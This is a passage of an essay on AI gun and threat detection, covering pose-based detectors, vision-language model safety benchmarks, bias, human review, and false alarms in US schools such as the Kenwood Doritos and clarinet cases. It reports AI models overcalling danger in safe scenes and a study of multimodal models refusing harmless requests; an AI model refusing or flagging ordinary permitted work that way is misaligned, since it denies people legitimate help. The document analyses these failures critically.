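These systems are hard to compare. Regio and Manssour complain in *FiDaSS* that work on threat detection lacks common benchmarks and standard datasets, which makes real-world performance hard to assess.

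### Body pose as a clue

People who aim a gun usually raise their arms and face the target, so several researchers have given detectors information about posture. In *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020) used software that marks 25 points on each person's body, such as the neck, elbows and wrists. They used the elbows and wrists to locate the hands, and a classifier then searched only those areas for a handgun. In a second version, the classifier also received a stick figure showing the person's pose.

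Their main test had 300 pictures containing 297 handguns. The number of false alarms follows from the precision and recall they report.

| Method | Handguns found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, whole picture | 177 | 46 |
| Hands only | 219 | 6 |
| Hands and pose | 249 | 22 |

Searching only the hands greatly reduced false alarms, since a gun-shaped shadow on a wall no longer counted. Adding the pose found another 30 guns but caused 16 more false alarms. In one picture, a person's posture and an object in their right hand together caused a false alarm that the hands-only version avoided. On the Monash pictures, adding the pose likewise raised the number of guns found from 61 to 101 and the number of false alarms from 2 to 11.

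Posture therefore helped to find blurred or hidden guns, but not to clear innocent people. The test was also poorly suited to measuring false alarms, because nearly every picture contained a gun. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues acknowledged that phones, keys and wallets might cause many errors in practice, and left the problem for later work.

In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, Maligireddy, Parla and colleagues (2025) again combined pose with weapon appearance, this time using newer software. Their first detector, which did not use pose, mistook an infrared thermometer and a mobile phone for guns. In another example, the software marks a student's book as a gun without pose information but not with it. The final system's average precision was about 98, and they say that using pose significantly reduces false identifications.

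The improvement may not have come from the pose information, because Maligireddy and colleagues also added 9,000 training pictures before they built the final system. They list only 50 harmless pictures among their 9,500 and do not report false-alarm rates with and without pose information. A fair test would have run the same trained detector twice on many pictures of people holding harmless objects, once with the pose information and once without.

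The system's definition of a threat is also very broad. It prints "Threat Detected!" if the distance from the hand to the centre of the gun is less than, for example, half the width of the box around the gun. Anyone holding a gun in the normal way will meet this test, whether a robber, a police officer or a child with a replica.

Future systems could judge posture more finely, but a child who plays at shooting copies the posture as well as the gun. If children aim toys the way adults aim pistols, the pose has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and says nothing about which it is. The calculation can even discard a useful clue. To remove the effect of distance from the camera, Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues rescaled every point on the body by the formula

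k = (j − j₀) / |j₀j₁|,

where j is the point's position in the picture, j₀ is the neck and |j₀j₁| is the distance from the neck to the lower spine. Dividing by the length of the torso makes a near person and a distant person the same size. It does the same to an adult and a child, so the stick figure loses most of the evidence that the person aiming the gun is four feet tall.

Research on detecting knives has had to pay more attention to the setting, because every kitchen has knives. Noever and Miller Noever (2020), in *Knife and Threat Detectors*, suggested treating a knife as more threatening if the hand is above the blade, as in a downward stab. They noted that a knife in a kitchen or workshop is threatening only when held in certain ways, but one in a primary school is alarming almost anywhere outside the cafeteria. They also admitted that a system relying on images alone may flag innocent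 interactions or miss real attacks. The setting helps less with toy guns, because they often turn up in schools, where a real gun would be most alarming.

### The robot that saw "probable terrorists"

*HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (Sawarkar, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2016) describes a six-wheeled robot that a team at an engineering institute in Mumbai built to enter dangerous buildings ahead of soldiers and help its operator tell terrorists from hostages. The robot carried a small drone and a camera. The camera sent video to a server, where one program found the people in each frame and another checked them for guns. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a green box around each unarmed person, labelled as a civilian, and a red box around each armed one, labelled "probable terrorist". A number on the box gave the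 supposed probability that the person was a terrorist.

The classifier was wrong 40% of the time on noisy video. A newer one would do much better, but even one that never made a mistake about guns would put a red box around a soldier, a hostage who had grabbed a rifle, and a child with a replica good enough to pass as a gun. It would put a green box around a terrorist who had put his weapon down and label it with a probability close to zero. The number on the box is the software's confidence that it has found a gun. Calling it the probability of terrorism assumes that everyone with a gun is a terrorist and no one else is.

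More accurate gun detection cannot correct that assumption. Sawarkar and colleagues did recognise one consequence, and wrote that a later version could distinguish an armed serviceman from an unknown armed person, perhaps by checking faces against a database. They also left the final decision to the operator. But the operator sees the software's conclusion before forming their own. In Taylor's experiment on police dispatchers, officers who could not see clearly relied heavily on what they had heard, which suggests that the software's conclusion can influence the operator's judgement. A label reading "gun, 80%" would have given the operator the same information without adding an accusation.

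### Harmless scenes that resemble emergencies

Vision-language models could in principle avoid this mistake, because they can describe a costume, a game or a film set without a separate label for each. But a model may describe a scene correctly and still misjudge it.

Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, tested this with 100 pairs of artificial pictures. One picture in each pair showed an emergency, such as a person in need of resuscitation, and the other showed a similar but safe scene, such as resuscitation practice on a mannequin. Three people checked every picture, and it was revised until all three agreed. The researchers then asked 17 models whether each situation looked dangerous or safe.

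Seven of the models missed few emergencies but labelled between 31% and 96% of the safe scenes dangerous. These rates are calculated from the precision and recall that Choi and colleagues report.

| Model | Emergencies missed (of 100) | Safe scenes called dangerous (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 54 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3 | 55 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 9 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 10 | 48 |
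| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 20 | 31 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 30 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 0 | 96 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Choi and colleagues give false-alarm rates of only 38% to 42% for the three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Those rates do not fit the paper's precision figures, but the counts in the table match its overall range of 31% to 96%.

Applying the shooting game's measures to GPT-4o's counts gives a d′ of about 1.95, so it could tell emergencies from safe scenes fairly well. Its threshold, c, was about −1.1, a much stronger leaning towards "dangerous" than the students showed towards shooting. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and nobody tested people on these pictures under time pressure. With enough time, people can evidently judge them correctly, since the researchers kept only pictures on which three people agreed.

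Choi and colleagues attribute 88% to 98% of the errors to what they call contextual overinterpretation, in which a model recognises the things in the picture but overestimates the danger. One model flagged a child's shirt as a choking hazard. But all 17 models got the same seven safe scenes wrong, and those errors were mostly visual. The scenes included a thunderstorm on the screen of a drive-in cinema, a flood on a poster, and ketchup that looked like blood. Several of them contain a picture or imitation of danger, as a game of soldiers does, so they are the test's closest match to children with toy guns.

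People make this kind of mistake too. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul responded to reports of fires that turned out to be fireplace videos on television.

The result also held for 25 pairs of real photographs, where four models called between 11 and 19 of the 25 safe scenes dangerous. Choi and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by instructing four of the models to choose "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk requiring action. The models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies, which is consistent with the instruction having only raised their threshold for calling a scene dangerous.

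Similar overreactions occur when people ask a model for help. *Is Your Multimodal Language Model Oversensitive to Safe Queries?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models sometimes refused harmless requests because of what was in an accompanying picture.

### Results from late 2026

All 17 models in that test are now old. More recent results come from a benchmark introduced in *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), which pairs a request with a picture that makes it safe or unsafe. For example, someone might ask for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains while standing either above a rail yard or on the track. The benchmark has 1,960 cases, 1,200 involving a chat assistant and 760 involving a robot or similar machine. Half of all the cases are safe.

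In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) ran seven current commercial models on the 1,200 chat cases. They counted invalid answers as errors, which mainly affected DeepSeek (41 answers) and GPT-6.1 Sol (25).

| Model | Errors on safe scenes | Errors on unsafe scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 17.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 15.7% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17.5% | 24.2% |
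| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.5% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 7.5% | 35.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.2% | 50.3% |

These models mostly erred by calling unsafe scenes safe, the opposite of the pattern that Choi and colleagues found. They could still overreact in the emergency test, where the safe pictures were full of alarming things such as smoke and bodies on the ground. In this test, the danger often depends on connecting an ordinary request with an ordinary place, so a model could easily miss it and still overreact to the emergency pictures. Running the late-2026 models on those pictures would show whether they do.

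Barrios and Barrios also found that many of the benchmark's answers could be guessed from image size. Its safe photographs came from a standard collection and its unsafe ones from the web, and the web pictures were larger. Labelling pictures "unsafe" based only on whether their longest side exceeded 640 pixels gave the right answer 82.3% of the time. Only Claude Opus 5.5, at 88.4%, did clearly better.

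They then selected 88 pairs in which the pictures were the same size. The size rule fell to 50%, which is chance, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%, Muse Spark 81.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0%. The better models were therefore using something other than size, although the set is small and the photographs may still differ in style. Gun detectors need a similar check. If the training pictures of guns came from films and those of harmless objects came from holiday snaps, a classifier could score well by recognising film lighting.

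Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests robots' judgements about safety more broadly. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) also generated "constitutions", sets of written rules to guide a robot's behaviour. With the best of these, a model's judgements matched the benchmark's answers 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or a human-written one. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the answers come from people's assessments of safety.

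An overall score of 84.3% does not show whether the robot was too cautious or too bold in the other cases, and that difference matters a great deal if the robot is armed. The benchmark tests language as well as vision. In the paired cases that Barrios and Barrios used, the safe and unsafe versions shared one picture and differed only in the request. When they removed the picture, the best small model still gave the unsafe case the higher danger score in about 76% of comparisons between a random safe case and a random unsafe one. ASIMOV results are good evidence that a model can identify pointing a knife at someone as unsafe, but weak evidence about whether it can tell that a boy is playing.

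### Seeing the difference and ignoring it

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, found a case in which models called harmless scenes dangerous mostly for reasons other than failing to see something. Zhou made 355 pairs of construction-site pictures that differed only in whether a worker stood near an excavator or at a safe distance. Of two open models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous and InternVL3.5-8B called 100% of them hazardous.

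Zhou could tell near scenes from far ones by reading both models' internal activity, and the models gave the near scene a higher hazard score in 79% and 73% of pairs. But the presence of a worker and an excavator in the same picture mattered much more than the distance between them. When Zhou removed the worker from the pictures, the share that Qwen classified as hazardous fell to 11%.

Zhou describes this with a simple equation. Leaving out random variation, the hazard score is

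S = b + Δ × r,

where r is 0 if the worker is far away and 1 if the worker is near, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and b is the score when the worker is far away. The model answers "hazard" whenever S is above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 2 and Δ is 1. The near scene then scores 3 and the far scene 2, so the model ranks them correctly but calls both hazardous.

A person with a gun-shaped object could produce the same effect if a model's training images and text usually linked guns with violence. The model might detect that the children are laughing and lower its score, but not by enough. Zhou did not test guns, so this is only a possibility. If it is correct, a better camera or more accurate recognition of facial expressions would help little.

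Barrios and Barrios found a similar gap between ranking and labelling in 14 open models small enough for a robot to carry. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, gave the more dangerous scene a higher score in 88% of the chat pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. For the two models that ranked the chat scenes best, a better threshold would close about a third to a half of the gap. Most of the rest came from safe scenes in one situation scoring higher than unsafe scenes in another, which no single threshold can correct.

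The models' answers to users were worse still. When someone asked Qwen3.5-2B an ordinary question that didn't mention safety, it warned of some risk for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. It answered the question about photographing trains by explaining shutter speeds, without mentioning that the user was standing on the track. Asking a model whether a scene is dangerous may therefore be a poor way to predict what a robot running on it would do when nobody asks about danger.

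### Race and other unequal errors

Software can use the same threshold for everyone and still raise more false alarms about one group. Suppose the threat scores of harmless people follow a bell curve, and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of harmless people will set off the alarm. If the software gives Black people scores that are 0.3 standard deviations higher for the same behaviour, about 4.5% of harmless Black people will set it off, nearly twice the rate. The overall accuracy would hardly change, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the difference.

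Researchers found racial bias in the shooting games by putting the same objects in the hands of Black and White men, and software needs the same test. Fraser and Kiritchenko made a set of pictures called PAIRS to study bias in vision-language models, using similar scenes with people who differ in race or gender. A similar set with toy guns, phones and real pistols would directly measure bias in threat judgements. It should also vary age, to test whether looking like a child lowers the threat score of someone holding a toy, and whether it does so equally for Black and White children.

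The tests of gun detectors and emergency scenes can't show whether the software judges people differently by race or age. Choi and colleagues report results by model and type of emergency, but not by the race or age of the people shown. Maligireddy and colleagues acknowledge that their training pictures may contain biases but don't measure them. Psychologists reliably find such bias in people, and people produced the pictures and labels that the software learned from, so the lack of results is no reason to be confident that the software is free of it.

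### More context, or no answer at all

Giving the software more information about the situation can reduce false alarms. Barrios and Barrios tried this with *VSCBench*, a dataset by Geng, Li and colleagues that measures both excessive and insufficient caution. In the part they used, each request came with three safe pictures and three unsafe ones. They compared each picture's danger score with the average for the six pictures for the same request, instead of applying one threshold to every picture.

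Across 14 models, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe scenes) from 67.8% to 77.2%. With the pictures shuffled between requests, balanced accuracy reached only 70.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing pictures that belonged to the same request, and 13 of the 14 models benefited.

A camera above a playground could do something similar, since it has thousands of earlier pictures of the same place. But Barrios and Barrios's groups always contained both safe and unsafe scenes, while nearly all of a playground's pictures show safe ones. A rule that flagged everything above the playground's average would flag about half of ordinary play. The camera would need to flag only scenes far outside the normal range, and it might still flag a toy gun on a playground where children seldom bring one.

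Extra information also helps only if the model gives it enough weight. Zhou made one model's decision depend on the model's internal record of the distance between worker and excavator. The model then judged 58% of safe scenes correctly, up from 36%, while catching the same share of hazards. This worked better than adjusting the threshold. Altering parts of the network directly did not eliminate the bias.

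Training may be a more practical way to achieve this. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) provides 10,115 pairs in which the question stays the same but a change in the picture changes the correct judgement. A similar dataset for toy guns would show the same object at a birthday party and in a bank robbery, though a model trained on it might only learn to associate balloons with safety.

The other remedy is to let the software pass a case to a person when it is unsure. It would dismiss cases that score below one threshold, raise the alarm for those above a higher one, and refer everything in between for human review. The benchmarks seldom measure this, because they usually force a choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

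A test by Barrios and Barrios shows how much work abstention might create. They used examples with known answers to set a threshold meant to miss only 10% of unsafe scenes, and applied it to the combined scores of two small models. On five sets of scenes, it kept misses close to 10% but cleared only 20% to 65% of the safe scenes. If everything else went to human review, people would have to check the other 35% to 80% of safe scenes. A stronger model would clear more, though they didn't try this with the commercial models.

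That may be acceptable for a few alarms a day but not for every person who walks past a camera. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alarms may also start to approve or dismiss them without looking carefully.

A more basic weakness of abstention is that it misses convincing toys. A detector's confidence falls when an object's shape is unclear, for example when a hand covers most of it, but a perfect replica in good light gets a high score and is not sent for human review. To catch such replicas, a designer would have to require review for another reason, such as the apparent age of the person holding the gun. The software would then be applying a policy about children, regardless of its confidence that the object is a gun.

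### What a photograph leaves out

Most of these tests use single pictures, which are easy to collect and label. But a photograph of the mother in the toy-gun scene would leave out her shout and the ten minutes the children had spent chasing each other before the soldier arrived.

*MCBench* (2026) adds sound. Each case combines a picture, an audio clip and something a person says, and the model has to use all three to decide whether the situation is safe. This is closer to what a robot with a microphone would need to do in the mother's scene. The picture alone would not be enough, and neither would the words, since the meaning of "Put that down!" depends on whether it is said to a child with a toy or a man with a pistol.

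Video can show how a scene changes over time, but the camera that Qi and colleagues designed uses several frames mainly to confirm that the same object keeps looking like a gun, which a good replica will. They were also working on software to recognise what the person was doing with the gun, which could be more useful. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a new version of ASIMOV with artificial videos and questions about the physical limits of particular robots. According to *ARC* (2026), models in the new tests understood danger better from text than from video, and small models running on the robot itself did worse than large ones in data centres. A robot that has to react within a second or has lost its connection may therefore have to rely on the weaker model.

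A model that is given a fixed picture or video also can't do anything to find out more, such as moving to see whether the barrel is solid plastic, calling to the children, or asking the mother what is happening. The tests score only its first answer, whereas an unsure guard would probably start by asking whether the gun was real.

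## Observation of gun detectors in schools

Many American schools now run gun detectors on live video from their security cameras. The software must detect whether an object in someone's hand is a gun, as it would on a robot or drone. The video shows real children, and a mistake can bring armed police, so these schools provide unusually direct evidence of what people do after a machine mistakes something harmless for a weapon.

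AI gun detection is spreading in schools. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the Virginia company Omnilert claims to have put its software in more than 600 schools. *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (Maryland Center for School Safety, 2025) found that four of Maryland's 24 school districts used AI video detection and six were considering it. Education Week (2026) mentions a Tennessee bill that would give districts grants to try weapons detectors.

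### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home from football practice. They were eating Doritos that their coach had handed out, according to the lawsuit they later filed, summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). One of the school's cameras was feeding video to Omnilert's gun detector. When the detector scores a possible gun above a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image before passing it to the school district.

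At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert sent an alert about 16-year-old Taki Allen, who had something in his hand. Five people from the school system and ten from the county police received it, according to an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, reported by the news outlet The Banner.

According to a timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager and a liaison from the county police had reviewed the alert and officially cancelled it by 7:06. Under the district's procedure, trained reviewers either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody is supposed to act on it. Other staff receive the alerts only for their information.

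The principal, one of these other staff, opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

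The lawsuit gives the most detailed account of the next few minutes, but its claims remain allegations. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another told the boys, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." A frightened boy might easily have run, and the officers might then have mistaken his running for a sign of guilt, much as a soldier might mistake the mother's running for an attack.

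Allen gave a similar description to the television station WMAR, though he remembered about eight cars. His grandfather told The Banner that a month later Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where the police had found him.

### What the picture showed and what people passed on

The first error was the detector's misreading of the image. The inspector general's office concluded that the detector had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the crisp packet alone. The image showed him holding an unidentified item at about hip or pocket height, tilted a little and sticking out slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson put more weight on the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image. Both explanations could be true. If the hand mattered most, though, training the detector on thousands of crisp packets would not fix the problem, because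 the next teenager may hold a phone or a glove in the same way. Body pose caused similar false alarms in laboratory tests.

*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) adds that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. The group represents the four students, who sued Omnilert, the county and several officials on 17 November 2026. If the figure is right, it is a good example of a confidence score that people could mistake for a probability. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district needed a call to the police, so if many of them had scores near 90%, those scores were very misleading as probabilities.

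Omnilert's reviewer then looked at the picture and passed it on, which the students' lawyers count as a second failure. Omnilert maintains that the system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. This is a fair description of the first two minutes, in which the district's reviewers received a doubtful picture and correctly rejected it.

The later failures were in how people passed on the alert. The inspector general's office found that someone zooming in on the video on a phone could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal said she noticed the message only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to the police, who told her they had already cleared the school grounds. The lawsuit alleges that she had sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. A screenshot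 is a bad way to pass on an alert because the alarming image doesn't include later updates.

The report also lost its uncertainty as people passed it on. Omnilert had reported a possible gun for someone to check, but the patrol officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. Taylor's experiment on dispatchers shows how risky such a change is. Nobody at Kenwood fired, and the officers may have recognised the crisps quickly, but they had already drawn their guns.

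The inspector general's office recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and hold regular training. The district said it had trained principals before the system went live, but it had no attendance records to prove it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* goes further, recommending that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers know when a call began with an automated alert. It also recommends that the designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

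Any of the checks on an alert's status would probably have kept the police away from Kenwood, and none requires a better detector. But these checks protect children only when a reviewer has correctly cancelled the alert. If Allen had been holding a realistic toy pistol, the reviewers might well have validated the alert, and an efficient dispatch system would have brought the police sooner.

The inspector general's office had also received complaints that the software flagged pupils of colour more than others. It found no bias, noting that the software analyses a moving object and takes no account of race or gender. This does not rule out bias, because a detector with no information about race may still be worse at separating a dark hand from a dark object in evening light. Testing for this would require counting false alarms by race and comparing them with the number of pupils of each race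 filmed.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white. Neither an audit of the software nor a single case could settle this, but the weapon identification experiments make it a reasonable question.

### A clarinet held like a rifle

On 9 December 2025, seven weeks after Kenwood, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a detector from a different company, ZeroEyes, flagged a figure in a corridor. ZeroEyes's software picks out possible guns, and employees with military or police experience check the images before anyone calls the police. The check did not stop this alert. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), the police received a description of a man in camouflage pointing a suspected weapon down the hallway "in the position of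 a shouldered rifle".

An officer searched classrooms and found no gunman or commotion. Dispatchers then told him the weapon might be a musical instrument. He went to the band room, where pupils were hiding, and found a boy in a military costume with a clarinet. It was a Christmas-themed dress-up day, and the boy had come as a soldier from the film *Red One*. The boy said he had not realised how he was holding the clarinet.

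Of the school cases, this is the closest to the children with toy guns. The object was a clarinet, but the boy's costume and posture made him look like a gunman. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), drawing on the police report, adds that he was wearing a tactical vest. The camouflage and vest would look like further signs of an attack to somebody at the company's headquarters, but anyone in the building who knew what day it was would recognise them as a costume. The description also called the middle-school pupil a man, which removed the best clue that this was play.

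Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made a mistake. He said the boy seemed to be aiming at a door and strongly resembled a gunman, and that it was better to send the police than not to. He added that school officials want an alert even "if you have a fraction of a doubt".

Alaimo's argument is stronger than the jokes about clarinets suggest, because with a classroom at risk it takes little evidence to justify acting. But he compares sending the police only with doing nothing. Someone could have rung the school office while the police were on their way and asked whether any pupils had come dressed as soldiers. He also leaves out the danger of the police response itself. An officer who met the boy in the corridor while expecting a man with a rifle would have had very little time to recognise a clarinet.

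The school put some of the responsibility on the children. In a letter, the principal asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon" at school. The letter did not mention the costume, and one mother criticised this omission because it made the system look sillier than it was. The advice may be prudent for a child under such cameras, but it requires twelve-year-olds to think about how a detector might classify the way they carry their instruments.

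### The Wi-Fi sensor at Hempfield

Cameras can find only guns that are in view. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, set out to find hidden ones. Its sensors, installed near school entrances, measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for disturbances like those a gun would cause. Reese (2025) reported in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* that Hempfield Area, a Pennsylvania school district, would be one of 15 to try it.

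CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, told CBS News that the model was 95% accurate and had shown a false-positive rate of about 4% in testing. He called these "great numbers", but a 4% false-positive rate would be far too high for a school entrance. If 4% means four false alarms for every hundred unarmed people, a school with 1,000 pupils would have 40 false alarms every morning, almost certainly with no pupil carrying a gun. The accuracy figure doesn't show that the model works well either, because nearly everyone is unarmed and a sensor that never raised an alarm would be right about nearly all of them.

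TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that CurvePoint's system kept confusing weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs during a trial. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, had hoped for 95% accuracy but told a local television station that it was "not near 95%". The school switched the system off. The district will get its money back because the full-time launch never happened. TribLive reports that CurvePoint would have charged $60,000 a year under the contract.

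Smith said that Hempfield had been a test site, not a working installation, and blamed conditions at the school for the unreliable results. The trial did serve its purpose by exposing the problem before anybody relied on the sensor, a better outcome than Kenwood's. But the conditions he blamed were presumably those of an ordinary school, where hundreds of teenagers carry metal objects through a door at the same time.

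Before the trial, Smith had been confident that the sensor could also find less conventional firearms if they were about the shape and size of a handgun or a long gun. Many toy guns are also about that shape and size, so a sensor is likely to flag more of these toys the more it relies on those features. It flags them inside a rucksack, where nobody can see an orange tip that would identify a toy.

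### Real guns, missed guns and missing totals

The companies' best defence is that their detectors find real guns. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told The Washington Post that the company had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. This figure comes from the seller and does not separate would-be attackers from, say, guards who carry guns lawfully. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, credits a system in one district with finding six real firearms. Six guns in schools would be a serious result, but judging the system would also require knowing how many false alarms it raised, how many guns it missed, and having some idea of whether staff would have found the six anyway.

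Seminole County, which runs the school in the clarinet incident, pays ZeroEyes $250,000 for its subscription. According to TechSpot, officials declined to say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

Baltimore County's school district has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert and had installed the software across all 165 of its schools by spring 2024. The number of cameras is uncertain, since the district has cited more than 7,000 and the inspector general 9,500. The inspector general's report found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software had flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required it to notify the police.

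At these rates, of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, about 400 were reported to the district and fewer than four needed the police. In their lawsuit, the students treat this as a false-alarm rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that the inspector general's finding was narrower, because some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or things that deserved a closer look.

The replicas are most relevant to the toy-gun case because they show that such objects do appear on school cameras. A district's results will depend on whether it counts a flagged toy as a correct detection, as some laboratory tests do, or as a false alarm. Neither total would show how often the police had confronted a child over a toy gun.

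The 1% figure also counts the alerts that *required* the police, not the times the police came. The reviewers cancelled the Kenwood alert, so by their judgement it did not require the police, yet officers arrived with guns drawn. A count of police visits would have to come from dispatch records, and would also show whether Kenwood was an isolated case. The AI Incident Database lists another reported false alert from Omnilert in the same county, at Parkville High School, after which staff moved students.

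Misses are harder to count because nobody investigates a gun that goes unnoticed. One became known in January 2025, when a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. Omnilert's detector was running but gave no alert before the shooting. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the gunman was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. An injured student has sued, alleging among other things that Omnilert failed to warn schools about such limits.

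The same company's product missed a gunman's pistol at Antioch, in Nashville, and raised a false alarm at Kenwood. A higher alert threshold might have prevented the false alarm, but a lower one would not necessarily have caught the gunman, because software cannot do much with a pistol that covers only a few pixels. Better camera positions could reduce misses of that kind without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

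Without these totals, parents cannot know what share of alerts are correct, what share of guns the detectors find, or whether false alarms disproportionately affect Black or younger pupils. Maryland's state study will not provide the totals for individual schools, because the law that ordered it keeps information about them confidential. Schools can reasonably hide which entrances have cameras, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a district had recorded, say, 3,000 alerts and two guns.

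### What human review catches

The Maryland Center for School Safety states that no available system identifies weapons with complete accuracy, so a person has to verify every alert. The Baltimore figures suggest that these checks prevent many needless police visits. If the police had responded to every object Omnilert's software flagged, they would have gone to the county's schools at least 2,500 times for each alert that needed them.

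People drew different conclusions from the same picture at Kenwood, so human reviewers do not always repeat the machine's mistake. Omnilert's reviewer passed the alert on and the principal reported it, but the three officials saw no threat. This may be partly because they had different jobs. A company reviewer decides whether a picture needs a second opinion, and will forward anything doubtful. The district's reviewers decide whether to involve the police, which takes more certainty. The principal had no defined part in the decision, and perhaps assumed that an alert forwarded by Omnilert's reviewer had already been confirmed.

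Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who has studied these systems, described to The Washington Post the pressure on a reviewer. A computer has reported a gun and seconds may matter, so the reviewer will lean towards calling it one. Far more people would remember a reviewer for dismissing a real rifle than for sending the police to look at a clarinet. The opposite danger is that a district official, spending two minutes on each alert, begins to cancel them out of habit and nobody notices until a real gun appears.

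Reviewers are good at catching errors that are visible in the image, such as a crisp packet or clarinet mistaken for a gun, if they examine it calmly and for long enough. At Lawton Chiles, dispatchers corrected the error after the lockdown had begun, but reports differ on how. The Washington Post reports that they recognised the clarinet in the flagged image, which would mean that ZeroEyes's reviewer had missed evidence already in the picture. WKMG News 6 reports that they went back to the school's security cameras, which would mean that they succeeded because they had looked at something new.

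A reviewer needs new information when the object is a convincing toy. Enlarging the frame does not make the toy look any less like a gun, and a box drawn around it directs attention away from the rest of the scene. Five reviewers who agreed that it was a pistol would add little to the judgement of one, because their judgements would not be independent.

Walk-through metal detectors have a better system for checking alerts. When one goes off, a member of staff takes the pupil aside and searches the bag, so the second judgement does not depend on the sensor. Anyone who picks up a plastic pistol will usually know what it is. An alert from a Wi-Fi sensor would need the same kind of search, since it comes with no picture of the object. Searches are slow, intrusive and expensive to staff. Maryland's districts named the need for dedicated staff as the main obstacle to buying detectors.

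Nobody can safely search a person who may be about to shoot, so reviewers of camera alerts need other sources. They could watch the minute of video before the alert or ask an adult nearby what is happening. The coach at Kenwood could have explained what the boys were holding if anyone had asked him. Asking takes seconds that a school does not have during a real attack, and speed is detector companies' main selling point. At Kenwood, though, eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, and six more before the police arrived. That was enough time to ask, but the procedure did not assign anyone to do so.

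### Drones for schools

Some companies want to send a machine to the scene ahead of the police. In June 2022, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced plans for small drones that could fire Tasers at gunmen in schools. A human operator would have decided when to fire. The company's ethics board had recently voted against even a limited trial with police forces, and nine of its members resigned within days of the announcement. Axon then paused the project.

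A Texas company called Campus Guardian Angel has since offered schools a system without Tasers. The drones are kept at the school, and the company's pilots fly them remotely after the school raises an alarm. The pilots can distract a gunman with lights and sirens, pepper-spray him or fly a drone into him. Florida set aside money for a trial in 2025. The pilots choose the target, so the drones, like the Reaper over Afghanistan, are not autonomous weapons.

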